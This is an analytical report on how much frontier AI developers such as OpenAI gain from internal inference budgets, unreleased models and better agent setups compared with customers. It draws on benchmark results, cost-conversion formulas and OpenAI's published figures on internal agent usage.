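# Frontier AI developers' internal inference budgets and the gap to public capability

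## What does it mean for a developer to be ahead of its own customers?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. They sell access to these models and also use them in-house, largely to write code and do research. A developer can use a model months before anyone outside the company can. It can also use far more computation on one problem than most customers would pay for, and it can remove restrictions that apply to customers. The internal lead is the difference between what a developer can do with its own systems and what an outsider can do with released models on the same date.

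Outsiders sometimes see evidence of such a lead. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 while holding back, for months, another model that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Acharya and Delaney, in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, treat this as an ordinary case and write that companies increasingly keep systems well ahead of public access to themselves. But nobody could tell from the medal-level result alone whether the model itself was better, had run for longer, or had better software around it. These are different kinds of lead, and they close in different ways.

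### Tokens, inference and agents

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, short chunks that are often a word or part of one. Developers first train the model by adjusting billions of internal numbers (the weights) using huge amounts of data. Running the finished model is called inference, and the computation it takes is inference compute. Training is mostly an up-front cost, but inference costs something with every token, so developers charge by the token. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the list price for outside customers as $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million tokens written. At those rates, a task in which the model reads 200,000 tokens and writes 50,000 costs $3.60. A task's inference budget is how much compute, or money for compute, someone allows for it.

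For years, a larger inference budget did little to improve a model's performance. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, place the turning point at OpenAI's o1 series in late 2024. These were early reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, had made them much better at using extra tokens. Inference scaling means improving performance by using more inference compute on each task, through longer reasoning, many parallel attempts, or both.

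Agents raised inference budgets further. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a browser. It may spend hours reading files, running programs and trying again after errors, and it may start other agents to help, so there is no natural limit on what one task can cost. Results also depend heavily on the setup, which is everything around the model that affects its performance, including tools, instructions, helper software, the number of agents, and the safeguards that make it refuse certain requests.

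### Two meanings of "internal deployment"

Researchers disagree about what counts as internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines it as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses nearly the same definition. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) counts any model that a developer uses for "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can buy it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues chose this definition because requiring exclusivity leaves out many models that do safety-critical work inside the company and are also on sale.

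The broad sense is more useful for studying a developer's lead over its customers. Under the narrow sense, internal deployment ends on the day of release, which excludes any advantage from budget or setup, even though a developer's staff may keep using a released model in ways that customers can't. Internal deployment here therefore means a developer's use of a model in its own work, whether or not it ever releases the model. An unreleased model is one that the developer runs but does not offer to the public.

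Kwon and Casper describe how much employees' use of a model can differ from customers' use. Customers get "tiered, metered, and logged access" through a fixed interface. Employees may be able to rewrite the model's standing instructions, connect it to the company's code and let one AI system call on others. Some employees work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Stix and colleagues add that safeguards often reduce capability, so a company has some reason to weaken them for its own staff. They acknowledge that parts of this picture are speculative, since they found no public evidence of what tools and permissions internal systems have.

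### Splitting the lead into model, budget and setup

Write capability as a function C(m, b, s), where m is the model, b the inference budget for one task and s the setup. C might be a percentage on a single test, or a score on a scale such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI builds by merging many benchmarks into one number per model. With 0 for the public version of each ingredient and 1 for the internal version, the internal lead is

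C(m₁, b₁, s₁) − C(m₀, b₀, s₀).

The obvious next step is to ask how many points each ingredient contributes. In general that question has no single answer. Take an invented case in which the setup stays the same throughout:

| | Public budget | Internal budget |
|---|---|---|
| Public model | 40 | 55 |
| Unreleased model | 52 | 75 |

The developer scores 75 and its customers score 40, so the lead is 35 points. If we raise the budget first and then swap the model, the budget adds 15 points (40 to 55) and the model adds 20 (55 to 75). If we swap the model first, the model adds 12 points (40 to 52) and the budget adds 23 (52 to 75). The budget's contribution is therefore 15 or 23 points depending on the order, and both figures are correct.

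The discrepancy comes from 8 points that appear only when the better model and the larger budget are combined (35 = 15 + 12 + 8). Averaging over the two orders gives 19 points for the budget and 16 for the model, but hides the joint 8 points by splitting them between the two. (With three ingredients, there are six orders to average over.) It is more useful to pick the order that matches a practical question. If the developer released its new model and customers kept their old budgets, they would gain 12 points and still be 23 behind. If customers instead got the developer's budget for the old model, they would gain 15 points and still be 20 behind.

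Real measurements show the same dependence on order, sometimes to an extreme degree. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for one model on a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The model was run at several levels of reasoning effort in two setups. The plain setup carried forward only the notes that the model chose to keep, while the richer one preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories. From low to maximum effort, the score rose from 17.5% to 62.7% in the plain setup and from 98.0% to 98.6% in the richer one. Of the 81.1 points between the lowest and highest of these four scores, extra effort therefore accounts for 45.2 if it is added before the switch to the richer setup, but only 0.6 if it is added afterward.

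Here the two ingredients substitute for each other, whereas in the invented case they reinforced each other. This is probably because a setup that solves nearly everything at low effort has little room to improve with more. The example is weakened because effort is only a rough stand-in for budget. In the plain setup, the low-effort run cost about $38,000, while the maximum-effort run cost about $26,000.

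The size of a lead always depends on the test that defines C, and any lead will look small on a test that public models have nearly solved. ARC Prize's *Results* for November 2026 include 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the same benchmark. An unreleased model could be far stronger than either and show almost no lead there.

### Gains that do not come from the model

Goemans and colleagues divide up similar territory for a different purpose. They are worried about regulation that examines a model once, before release, and then assumes that its abilities stay put. Their term "non-model gains" covers improvements that do not come from pre-training (the first and broadest stage of training) or from the standard training that follows it. They distinguish three kinds:

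- Inference gain comes from more compute at the time of use. This is the budget, b.
- Systems gain comes from tools, elaborate prompting, software that coordinates several agents, and fine-tuning (extra training) for a narrow purpose. Most of this is setup, s. Fine-tuning changes the weights, however, so in the split above it makes a new model and belongs under m.
- Asset gain comes from combining a model with something that its developers and testers do not have, such as classified data, a government's specialist knowledge or restricted hardware.

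C(m, b, s) has no separate variable for asset gain, which would be part of the setup. Under the paper's definition, the outsider holds the asset, so asset gain reduces the developer's lead. For example, an intelligence agency with a public model and a store of undisclosed software flaws might do things that the model's developer could not. Developers also have restricted assets, such as their own code and experimental results, which can increase their lead.

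A developer can also be behind its customers. Goemans and colleagues point out that a model's performance depends on finding the best supporting software, which the developer may not do before release. With thousands of outside teams trying, one may get more out of a released model than its developer did. A newer internal model could easily outweigh that advantage, but a claim that the developer is also ahead on supporting software needs separate evidence.

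The paper considers the objection that the base model still sets the limits. The best-known successes of clever setups used models at or near the frontier. One example is Big Sleep, a Google DeepMind system that was the first language-model agent to find a previously unknown software vulnerability. Goemans and colleagues accept that the model matters, but reply that its relative importance may shrink and that more people can reach dangerous results as the general level of capability rises. Much of this argument is about the joint points in the split. They expect basic tools to add less as models improve, while complex arrangements of agents may add more. If so, a developer with both an unreleased model and an elaborate setup could be further ahead than either advantage would suggest separately.

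### What customers cannot buy and what they do not buy

Customers cannot buy some of a developer's advantages at any advertised price. They cannot buy an unreleased model, and the time between its first internal use and its public availability is the release lag. They cannot exceed their rate limits, the caps on how much they may use in a given period, and they usually cannot get a version without safeguards. Some models are available only under restricted access. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Mythos Preview went only to a strictly limited group from early April 2026. Anthropic explains that the successor, Mythos 5.2, is the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2 but without Fable's strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, so any difference in what the two can do comes from their setup. Organisations in those fields can apply for Mythos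 5.2.

Other advantages are available to customers but go unused. A customer can choose a higher effort level, run more agents, or pay double for Anthropic's fast mode, which produces tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly. A good setup can even save money. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official test software, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of deleting them, the score rose to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI already used both settings in its own products and offered them to outside programmers, so any customer could close the 25-point gap between the official score and OpenAI's in-house score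 by changing those two settings.

Public capability is what an outsider can get done with released models at the prices and limits open to ordinary customers, which is more than most customers actually do. In the invented example, suppose a typical customer's budget gets 40 points, and the largest budget within the public limits would take the same model to 50. Of the 15 points between 40 and 55, ten then depend on spending and five on access. Measured against public capability, the lead is 25 points instead of 35. The larger figure still matters for predicting who will get a result first, because a capability produces no results if nobody pays to use it. Outsiders with enough money can measure the ten points themselves, but not the other 25.

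A company's total inference use is also easily confused with its budget for one task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures the volume of internal use, both per researcher per day, valued at list price, and in agent-workdays, each equal to one agent running for eight hours. If 1,000 researchers each use $500 of inference a day, the company uses $500,000 worth daily. But if each researcher spreads that $500 over 50 tasks, the budget per task is $10, which almost any business customer could match. A single $100,000 attempt at one hard problem would barely change the monthly total, but it might reveal far more about what the model can do.

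Charnock and colleagues suggest that the share of a developer's internal inference that goes to its internally deployed models could help outsiders predict what those models can do, because inference scaling raises effective capability. The share would be a weak guide to whether a developer can do a single task that its customers can't, since it doesn't distinguish many small jobs from one very large one. It would be more informative about AI research automation, which means using AI systems to develop better ones. There, many small tasks may together speed up progress even if customers could do any one of them.

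## How much more can the same model do with a larger inference budget?

With the model and setup fixed, a developer can use a larger inference budget in three ways. It can let the model reason for longer, run the model many times on the same problem and choose among the answers, or have several agents divide the work. All three have diminishing returns, and on some tasks additional inference stops helping almost immediately.

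### Longer reasoning

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the text so far. If it can write at length instead of answering immediately, it can record intermediate results, test them and abandon approaches that fail. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Oxford University researcher Toby Ord compared the model to an employee with a report to write. An employee with ten minutes writes down whatever comes to mind, while one with a hundred minutes can draft, criticise and rearrange the report before the client sees the final version.

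*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) reports that using ten times the inference compute can improve performance roughly as much as using three to ten times the pre-training compute, though the gains often level off after a few tenfold increases. This ratio comes from a 2023 Epoch AI study that predates reasoning models, so it may understate the gains from inference compute now.

Between models of similar strength, even a small multiple of the inference budget can change the ranking. Goemans and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model with public weights, which beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the index of the independent tester Artificial Analysis only at its maximum effort setting and tied with its rivals one setting lower, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in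 *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

Extra reasoning stops helping when the model has nothing left to work out or keeps working from a wrong idea. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) compares two effort settings of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. On tasks that o3 solved at both settings, the high setting consistently used more tokens to reach the same answers. The answers that took longest were also the most likely to be wrong, probably because hard tasks take longer, not because long reasoning causes mistakes. A model can also take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so reasoning past that limit requires deleting or summarizing earlier work.

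### Many attempts at the same problem

Suppose that one attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, and that attempts are independent, so a failure leaves the chances of the next attempt unchanged. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 2%, the chance of at least one success is 18% after ten attempts and 87% after 100. The chance grows almost in proportion to spending at first, but later attempts mostly repeat successes the developer already has, so getting from 87% to 95% takes about 50 more attempts. If p is 0.01%, the chance after 100 attempts is still only about 1%.

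The formula gives the chance that a right answer is somewhere in the pile. The developer still has to find it. If nobody can tell a right answer from a wrong one, the only option is to pick at random, and the chance of handing over a right answer is 2% however many attempts there are. Now suppose that an automatic checker accepts every right answer but also accepts 5% of the wrong ones. Of the answers it accepts, a share of

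0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 29%

are right. Picking one accepted answer at random then gives these chances of success:

| Attempts | Perfect checker | Checker that accepts 5% of wrong answers | No checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 15% | 2% |
| 100 | 87% | 29% | 2% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 29% | 2% |

The flawed checker lowers the success rate by three percentage points with ten attempts and by 58 with 100, beyond which more spending brings no gain. Raising the ceiling to 95% would require a checker that accepts only about one wrong answer in a thousand. So the more a developer spends on repeated attempts, the more the result depends on the quality of the checking.

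Voting, which means running the model many times and taking the most frequent answer, is a common substitute for a checker. It works well if the right answer comes up in 40% of attempts and no wrong answer comes up in more than 20%. But if the right answer comes up in 2% of attempts and one wrong answer comes up in 30%, more attempts make voting more likely to pick the wrong answer.

Ord accordingly expects inference scaling to help most where people can verify a solution objectively, as in some mathematics and programming. Tests can check a program and proof-checking software can check a formal proof, but there is no comparable test for a forecast or a research plan. A developer with a very large budget may therefore be far ahead of its customers at finding proofs and software flaws but hardly ahead at judgement.

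Assuming that attempts are independent also tends to overstate the gains, because they all come from the same model and tend to fail on the same problems. Suppose the model solves 2% of a large set of problems on its first attempt. That score is consistent with very different results from 100 attempts with a perfect checker. If every problem has a 2% chance of being solved on each attempt, the model will solve 87% of them. If half the problems have a 4% chance and the model can never solve the other half, it will solve only 49%. If 4% of the problems have a 50% chance and the model can never solve the rest, the total stays at about 4% however large the budget. Uneven difficulty can only lower the result, so putting an average p into the formula gives an upper limit rather than a forecast.

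### Teams of agents

In a typical team, one agent splits the task into parts and starts another agent on each. Every agent has its own context window, so together they can work through far more text than one agent could hold. The first agent then combines their results, often after a separate agent has checked them.

Much of the benefit comes from checking the work in stages. In a hypothetical task with ten stages, each of which succeeds 80% of the time, a single run gets through all ten 11% of the time (0.8^10). Three complete runs, with a way to recognise a good one, raise this to 29% but use three times the compute. If a checker can catch a mistake at the end of each stage, and the team can try each stage up to three times, each stage succeeds 99.2% of the time (1 − 0.2^3) and the whole task 92% of the time. Average compute is only 24% higher than for a single run, plus whatever the checks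 use.

This needs a reliable test at every stage, and many tasks do not have one. Coordinating a team also takes compute, because each agent has to read its instructions and write a report. If the first agent divides the task badly, every other agent works from that mistake, and their errors are correlated again.

Teams also don't clearly separate inference budget from setup. Goemans and colleagues give the example of an agent that looks for security flaws. Its tools and instructions help it recognise a flaw, and its inference compute lets it scan many databases and test many ways of breaking in. More compute would do little without the right tools, and vice versa.

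### Two budgets for o3

The best-documented comparison of one system at two budgets dates from December 2024, when OpenAI had a preview of o3 that it had not released. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of coloured-grid puzzles in which the test-taker infers a rule from a few examples. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives these results for 100 private tasks:

| | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
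|---|---|---|
| Attempts per task | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens for all 100 tasks | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Estimated cost per task | $26 | $4,560 |
| Minutes per task | 1.3 | 13.8 |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |

Using about 172 times as much compute raised the score by 11.8 points and cut the errors roughly in half. The dollar figures are estimates, since ARC Prize priced the tokens at $80 per million, the rate for a later product, o3-pro. The token counts are firmer, and dividing them by the number of attempts gives about 56,000 tokens per attempt at both budgets. OpenAI therefore used the extra compute for more attempts rather than longer ones. It must have run many of them in parallel, because the time per task rose only about elevenfold. Ord told 80,000 Hours that the preview wrote as much text as the Encyclopaedia Britannica to solve one task of a kind that his ten-year-old can do in a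 couple of minutes.

These scores don't fit the simple formula, which assumes that every task has the same chance of success and that the system always recognises a right answer. Under those assumptions, 75.7% with six attempts would imply a success rate (p) of about 21% per attempt, and 1,024 attempts would solve everything. One task in eight remained unsolved. Either some tasks were beyond the model's ability, or the system failed to choose right answers it had generated. The published figures don't show which, because ARC Prize could only presume that some kind of evaluator model guided the search.

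OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. In ARC Prize's tests, it scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. At high effort it returned answers for only 37 of the 100 tasks, too few for a fair score. The medium score was 34.5 points below the preview's score at its larger budget, but only part of that difference can be due to budget. OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and other products, and that it was not available with the preview's level of inference compute. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training tasks, but did not train the released model on them directly. The 11.8-point difference between the preview's scores at its two budgets is therefore a better measure of the effect of a larger inference budget.

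Google made a similar split in summer 2025 with Deep Think, a mode that lets its Gemini models spend much longer on a problem. It gave the version that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad to a small group of mathematicians and academics. Subscribers got a faster version, which Google rated at bronze level. Google described the faster version as a variation of the gold-medal one, so here too the model may have changed along with the budget.

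On ARC-AGI-1, Gemini 3 Pro scored 75% at $0.49 per task, and Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 87.5% at a cost that *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), a forum comment, presumes to be about $44. If that is right, spending about 90 times as much raised the score by 12.5 points, close to what OpenAI gained from its 172-fold increase a year earlier. This pattern may not hold more generally, because both comparisons start at about 75% on the same benchmark, where the easy tasks are already solved and only about 25 points remain.

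### When the setup does the work

A high score from a developer's own test can look like the result of a large inference budget when it is due to the setup. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games without instructions. ARC Prize, which Mowshowitz quotes, got that score with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, while the same model scored 70.3% with the standard setup.

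ARC Prize has not listed costs for those two runs, but it did for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, and there the higher-scoring run cost less. The best run in the adapted setup scored 99.9% for about $19,000, while the 62.7% in the standard setup cost about $26,000. On the games the model solved in both setups, it used 49% fewer tokens in the adapted one and finished 3.66 times as fast, according to ARC Prize. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that with reasoning effort set to "none", the model scored 96.7% in the adapted setup, 34 points more than it did at maximum effort in the standard one.

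The likely reason is that the standard setup makes the model redo reasoning it has lost. No reasonable number of extra tokens per move makes up for this. An outsider who attributed the gap to budget would conclude that only a rich developer could close it.

Sometimes a larger budget is combined with a better setup. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan moves. With the same weights, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games using this software and 13.33% using the official setup. However, Zeng and colleagues used a higher effort setting to rerun every game that scored below 80, and kept the better of the two results. Some of the gain therefore came from making extra attempts and using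 the game's real score to choose between them, and no such score is available for a new research problem.

### Converting a budget into months

A budget advantage can also be expressed as time. If the cost of reaching a given score keeps falling, customers will eventually be able to afford what only the developer can afford today. Let g be the factor by which that cost falls each year. A score that costs M times a customer's budget now will cost M / g^t times that budget after t years. The customer can afford it when g^t = M, which gives

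t = ln M / ln g.

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), an Epoch AI report, estimates g at 13 on average since 2023. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, explain that they found the cheapest way at each date to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. With g = 13, each tenfold increase in budget is worth about 11 months, so a hundredfold increase is worth about 22.

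The result depends heavily on g, which varies widely between tasks. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, the cost of scoring 75% fell from 30 cents a question to $0.0004 in under 18 months. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, puts this fall at roughly 725-fold, which works out at about 80-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) lists earlier estimates of 3.23-fold a year on AIME 2024 and 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500, both mathematics benchmarks.

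| Yearly fall in cost | Lead from a 10-fold budget | Lead from a 100-fold budget |
|---|---|---|
| 3.23-fold (AIME 2024) | 24 months | 47 months |
| 13-fold (average of five benchmarks) | 11 months | 22 months |
| 24.5-fold (MATH 500) | 9 months | 17 months |
| 80-fold (GPQA Diamond) | 6 months | 13 months |

Ord's exchange rate can be used to check the 11-month figure above. He cites an Epoch AI estimate that the compute used to pre-train language models grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024. If a tenfold increase in the inference budget is equivalent to using 3 to 10 times the pre-training compute, it is worth 8 to 17 months of growth at that pace, a range that includes the 11 months. This calculation ignores improvements in training methods, which would shorten the lead. Ord also thinks pre-training compute has grown more slowly since 2024, which would lengthen it.

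The o3 preview provides a test of the conversion. Under the conversion, with M = 172 and g = 13, a customer with $26 per task would have waited 24 months to reach 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1. But Gemini 3 Deep Think reached that score after 11 months, at the presumed $44 per task. If that cost is about right, the wait at $26 was probably little more than a year. Costs on ARC-AGI-1 may have fallen unusually fast because it was a famous target and several companies were competing on it. Still, 22 months for a hundredfold budget seems more likely to be too long than too short.

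The conversion holds only under certain conditions, the most important being that the model can reach the score with extra spending. Even at its larger budget, the o3 preview failed about 9% of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks. If a model can't solve a problem at any budget, spending more gives its developer no lead on that problem, and both the developer and its customers have to wait for a better model. M must also be the lowest multiple that would reach the score. If a developer spends 100 times as much on a result that needed only five times as much, its lead is 8 months, not 22. Cheaper models also help customers only once customers can use them, so a developer that keeps its most efficient model to itself prolongs its lead.

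M also depends on the customer. Ord points out that OpenAI already charges ten times as much for the tier with the most inference compute. A customer who pays for that tier may have closed a tenfold gap without waiting, leaving only the multiple beyond what outsiders can buy.

A developer can't give every task a much larger inference budget. Better pre-training improves every later answer, but extra inference takes more compute on each task. Ord calculates that if a model needs 100 times the inference compute per task, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. A hundredfold budget can therefore put a developer well over a year ahead on a few chosen problems, while its staff do most of their daily work on budgets that many customers could match.

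## How much inference do developers use internally, compared with their customers?

OpenAI has twice published figures on its own researchers' use of AI agents. In September 2026, it wrote that the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at list prices by mid-August. By October the median was $2,400, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's second report, from November. An outside company could buy the same number of tokens, but at $2,400 a day it would pay $600,000 over 250 working days for each employee who used that many.

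### What the two reports measure

| OpenAI's research organisation | Mid-August 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median researcher, per day | over $600 | $2,400 |
| Heavy users, per day | over $7,000 | about $23,000 |
| Agent-workdays per human workday | 3.1 | 5.7 |

The August figure for heavy users is the 90th percentile, so one researcher in ten used at least that much. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives the October figure as the daily bill of "top researchers". This is probably also the 90th percentile, since OpenAI used that measure in September.

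OpenAI counts every member of its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. Including managers who spend the day in meetings lowers the median, so the typical figure for someone who writes code all day is probably higher. The September figures cover "most, but not all" use of coding agents, because the tools change too quickly for OpenAI to track everything.

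OpenAI calculates agent-workdays by adding up the time that all agents ran. Before June 2026, the total was still lower than the hours that people worked. The October figure is an elevenfold increase, according to The Rundown AI, so it started at about half an agent-workday. Running time measures activity but is a poor measure of the quality of the work. An agent that watches a training run for eight hours counts the same as one that writes code for eight hours, and OpenAI lists monitoring runs among the uses that grew most between January and August.

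The median understates total use, because a few people use far more than everyone else. In August, a tenth of researchers used at least $7,000 a day and another 40% used at least $600. Even if the other half used nothing, the average was at least

0.1 × $7,000 + 0.4 × $600 = $940.

The same calculation for October gives an average of at least $3,260, if $23,000 is the 90th percentile. The true averages are probably much higher. If use follows a lognormal distribution (a common shape for lopsided quantities such as incomes), the median and 90th percentile imply averages of about $3,800 in August and $11,400 in October.

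These averages give a rough inference budget for one task. In October, agents ran for about 46 hours per researcher per day (5.7 × 8), so an hour of agent time cost at least $71 at list prices, and about $250 on the lognormal assumption. At those rates, an agent that worked alone for three hours would have used between $200 and $750 of inference. Many business customers could pay that for a task that mattered to them, and it is far below the estimated $4,560 per puzzle that OpenAI's o3 preview used at its larger budget in 2024. A few tasks may have cost far more than the average, but the figures suggest that most of OpenAI's daily use comes from many agents doing moderately priced work.

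### A doubling every month

For Epoch AI, Edelman and Emberson (2026) estimated the growth rate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. They valued researchers' use at list prices and applied breakpoint fits, which estimate separate growth rates for successive periods and the dates when the rate changed. The monthly doubling describes only the recent period.

The estimate has since passed a small test. Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* dates it to 5 October 2026, six weeks before OpenAI published its October figures. Doubling monthly from mid-August would have taken the median from $600 to $2,400 in two months, the figure OpenAI then reported. Heavy users' spending grew a little more slowly, by a factor of about 3.3.

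Growth may have been less steady than a doubling time suggests. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, describes OpenAI's September chart as showing a median near $50 a day in April, about $150 to $165 into July, and then about $600. Tunguz, an investor, reads the same chart as showing $14 a day in late March. Willison guesses that the jump to $600 came when researchers got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. If so, use rises in steps when a new model arrives, and a forecast based on smooth doubling could be off several-fold in any given month.

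A new model can also raise the dollar figure without any increase in tokens, if its list price is higher. Running time rose by a factor of only 1.8 between August and October, while the median and the heavy users' figure rose three- to fourfold. An hour of agent time therefore seems to have become about twice as expensive. Agents may have produced more tokens per hour, or researchers may have switched to a dearer model. (An unreleased model has no list price at all, so anyone who values its use this way has to borrow a price from another model.)

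This pace cannot last long, because twelve more doublings would multiply the median by 4,096, to almost $10 million per researcher per day by October 2027. Prices or the supply of chips would stop the growth well before then.

### OpenAI's staff and its customers

Neither report compares researchers with customers. The best comparison comes from *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, June 2026), a study of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work. It uses Codex and ChatGPT usage data to compare people on personal plans, people on business and enterprise plans, and OpenAI's own workers. Automated classifiers sorted the requests so that no researcher read the messages. For the comparison of task types, the researchers sampled 4% of outside users.

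All of them were OpenAI employees or paid contractors. The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex* points out that every number comes from the company that sells the product. OpenAI has an interest in presenting heavy use as the future norm. No outsider has its logs, but the differences between the groups are too large for small measurement choices to explain.

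| June 2026 | Personal accounts | Organisations | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users who had used Codex in the past 28 days | under 1% | 17.3% | almost all |
| Codex's share of output tokens, with ChatGPT making up the rest | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Users who never ran two agents at once during one week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |
| Codex users who used a skill during one week | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

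Johnston and colleagues found that 28.6% of OpenAI's staff ran five or more agents at once at some point in the week, while most outside users who ran agents in parallel never ran more than two at once. Agents counted as concurrent if they worked in separate threads and overlapped for more than 30 seconds.

On 11 June, the median OpenAI employee had Codex running for 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile averaged about 71 hours a day, equivalent to three agents running around the clock. Johnston and colleagues say that running time was substantially lower outside the company, and that the median customer used Codex only now and then during the day. The gap also grew among the heaviest users. Daily running time at the 99th percentile rose by nearly 88% at OpenAI in the two months to June. Over the study period, it rose by about 50% on personal accounts and 25% in organisations. These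 times include pauses of up to 30 minutes between an agent's responses, when the agent may only be waiting for a program to finish.

The 2.5 hours in June and the 3.1 agent-workdays (almost 25 hours) in August aren't comparable, so they don't show tenfold growth. The June figure is the median for the whole company, including lawyers and recruiters. The August figure is an average for the research organisation, and the heaviest users pull that average up. The method for counting concurrent agents also differs. OpenAI's later reports include agents that other agents started, which helps explain why more than two thirds of researchers had an average daily peak of at least four agents in October.

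The token shares in the table show which product people used, but not how much they used it. To track the amount, Johnston and colleagues set each OpenAI department's median token use to 1 in November 2025. By June 2026, the median had risen at least tenfold in every department. In a companion post, OpenAI reports increases of 56-fold in research, 32-fold in customer support, 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in legal work. The research increase implies a doubling about every 38 days, which is close to Epoch AI's later estimate, although Epoch measured dollars rather than tokens.

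According to Johnston and colleagues, people at outside organisations in June 2026 divided their work between Codex and ChatGPT much as OpenAI's staff had in the second half of 2025. If they also used about as many tokens per person as OpenAI's staff had in November 2025, then by June the median OpenAI employee was using at least ten times as many tokens as a counterpart outside, and the median researcher more than 50 times as many. The assumption about token use is a guess, so these multiples could easily be several times too high or too low.

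Some customers' usage is much closer to that of OpenAI's staff than the typical customer's is. The average engineer on an organisational account produced 26.8% of their output tokens with Codex, but Codex accounted for 88.3% of the output tokens from all such engineers combined. A minority of heavy users therefore produces most of the total, and these users are a better guide to public capability than the median customer.

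### Habit, cost and access

Johnston and colleagues treat OpenAI as an unusual workplace, where staff know the models well, colleagues share techniques, managers support the use of agents, and there are "no quantity restrictions on AI usage". They suggest that current use at OpenAI shows what use elsewhere may look like once the obstacles to adoption are small. On this reading, much of the gap between staff and customers comes from habits that customers can change and costs that they can pay, rather than from models that they cannot get.

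The spread of Codex within OpenAI is evidence that habit affects how much people use AI. In January 2026, more than half of engineers' AI use was already through Codex, while the legal and recruiting departments hardly used it. In April, the share in departments like these rose from roughly 20% to 75% within a month, during a company-wide effort that included training sessions. Improvements to the product probably also contributed. Lawyers and engineers had the same unlimited access, so access can't explain why the lawyers started later.

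Customers also differ from one another. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that leading customer companies have the same models as the rest but delegate whole tasks and connect agents to company data. At these companies, 21% of active users use plugins (packages of instructions and connections to other software) each week, compared with 9% at typical companies and 95% inside OpenAI. Customers with no special access are also quickly becoming more ambitious. Johnston and colleagues estimate that the share of Codex users on personal accounts who made at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026.

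Cost will keep many customers from using as many agents as OpenAI's staff do. An OpenAI researcher can start a fifth agent without asking what it costs, but a customer has to pay for it. ITPro reports that Microsoft has joined a growing list of companies trying to reduce rising costs by cracking down on "tokenmaxxing", or using as many tokens as possible. Some of OpenAI's use may be waste that a paying customer would cut. Its staff also do more experimental and research work than outside organisations, and a company with less of that work might never want so many agents, however cheap they became.

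OpenAI's own use is also growing, so customers could reach its current level without changing the ratio between them. If use doubles every month and customers follow the same path six months behind, they will always use one sixty-fourth as much as OpenAI (2^6 = 64).

Early access to models also plays some part. The argument from habit works best when staff and customers have the same models, but OpenAI's researchers sometimes have newer ones. If access to GPT-6 Astra caused the jump in summer 2026, as Willison guesses, then the unreleased model and the high spending reinforced each other. The Rundown AI suggests that this combination could be a competitive advantage, because early access gives a developer time to learn how to use a model and a large inference budget lets it apply what it learns widely.

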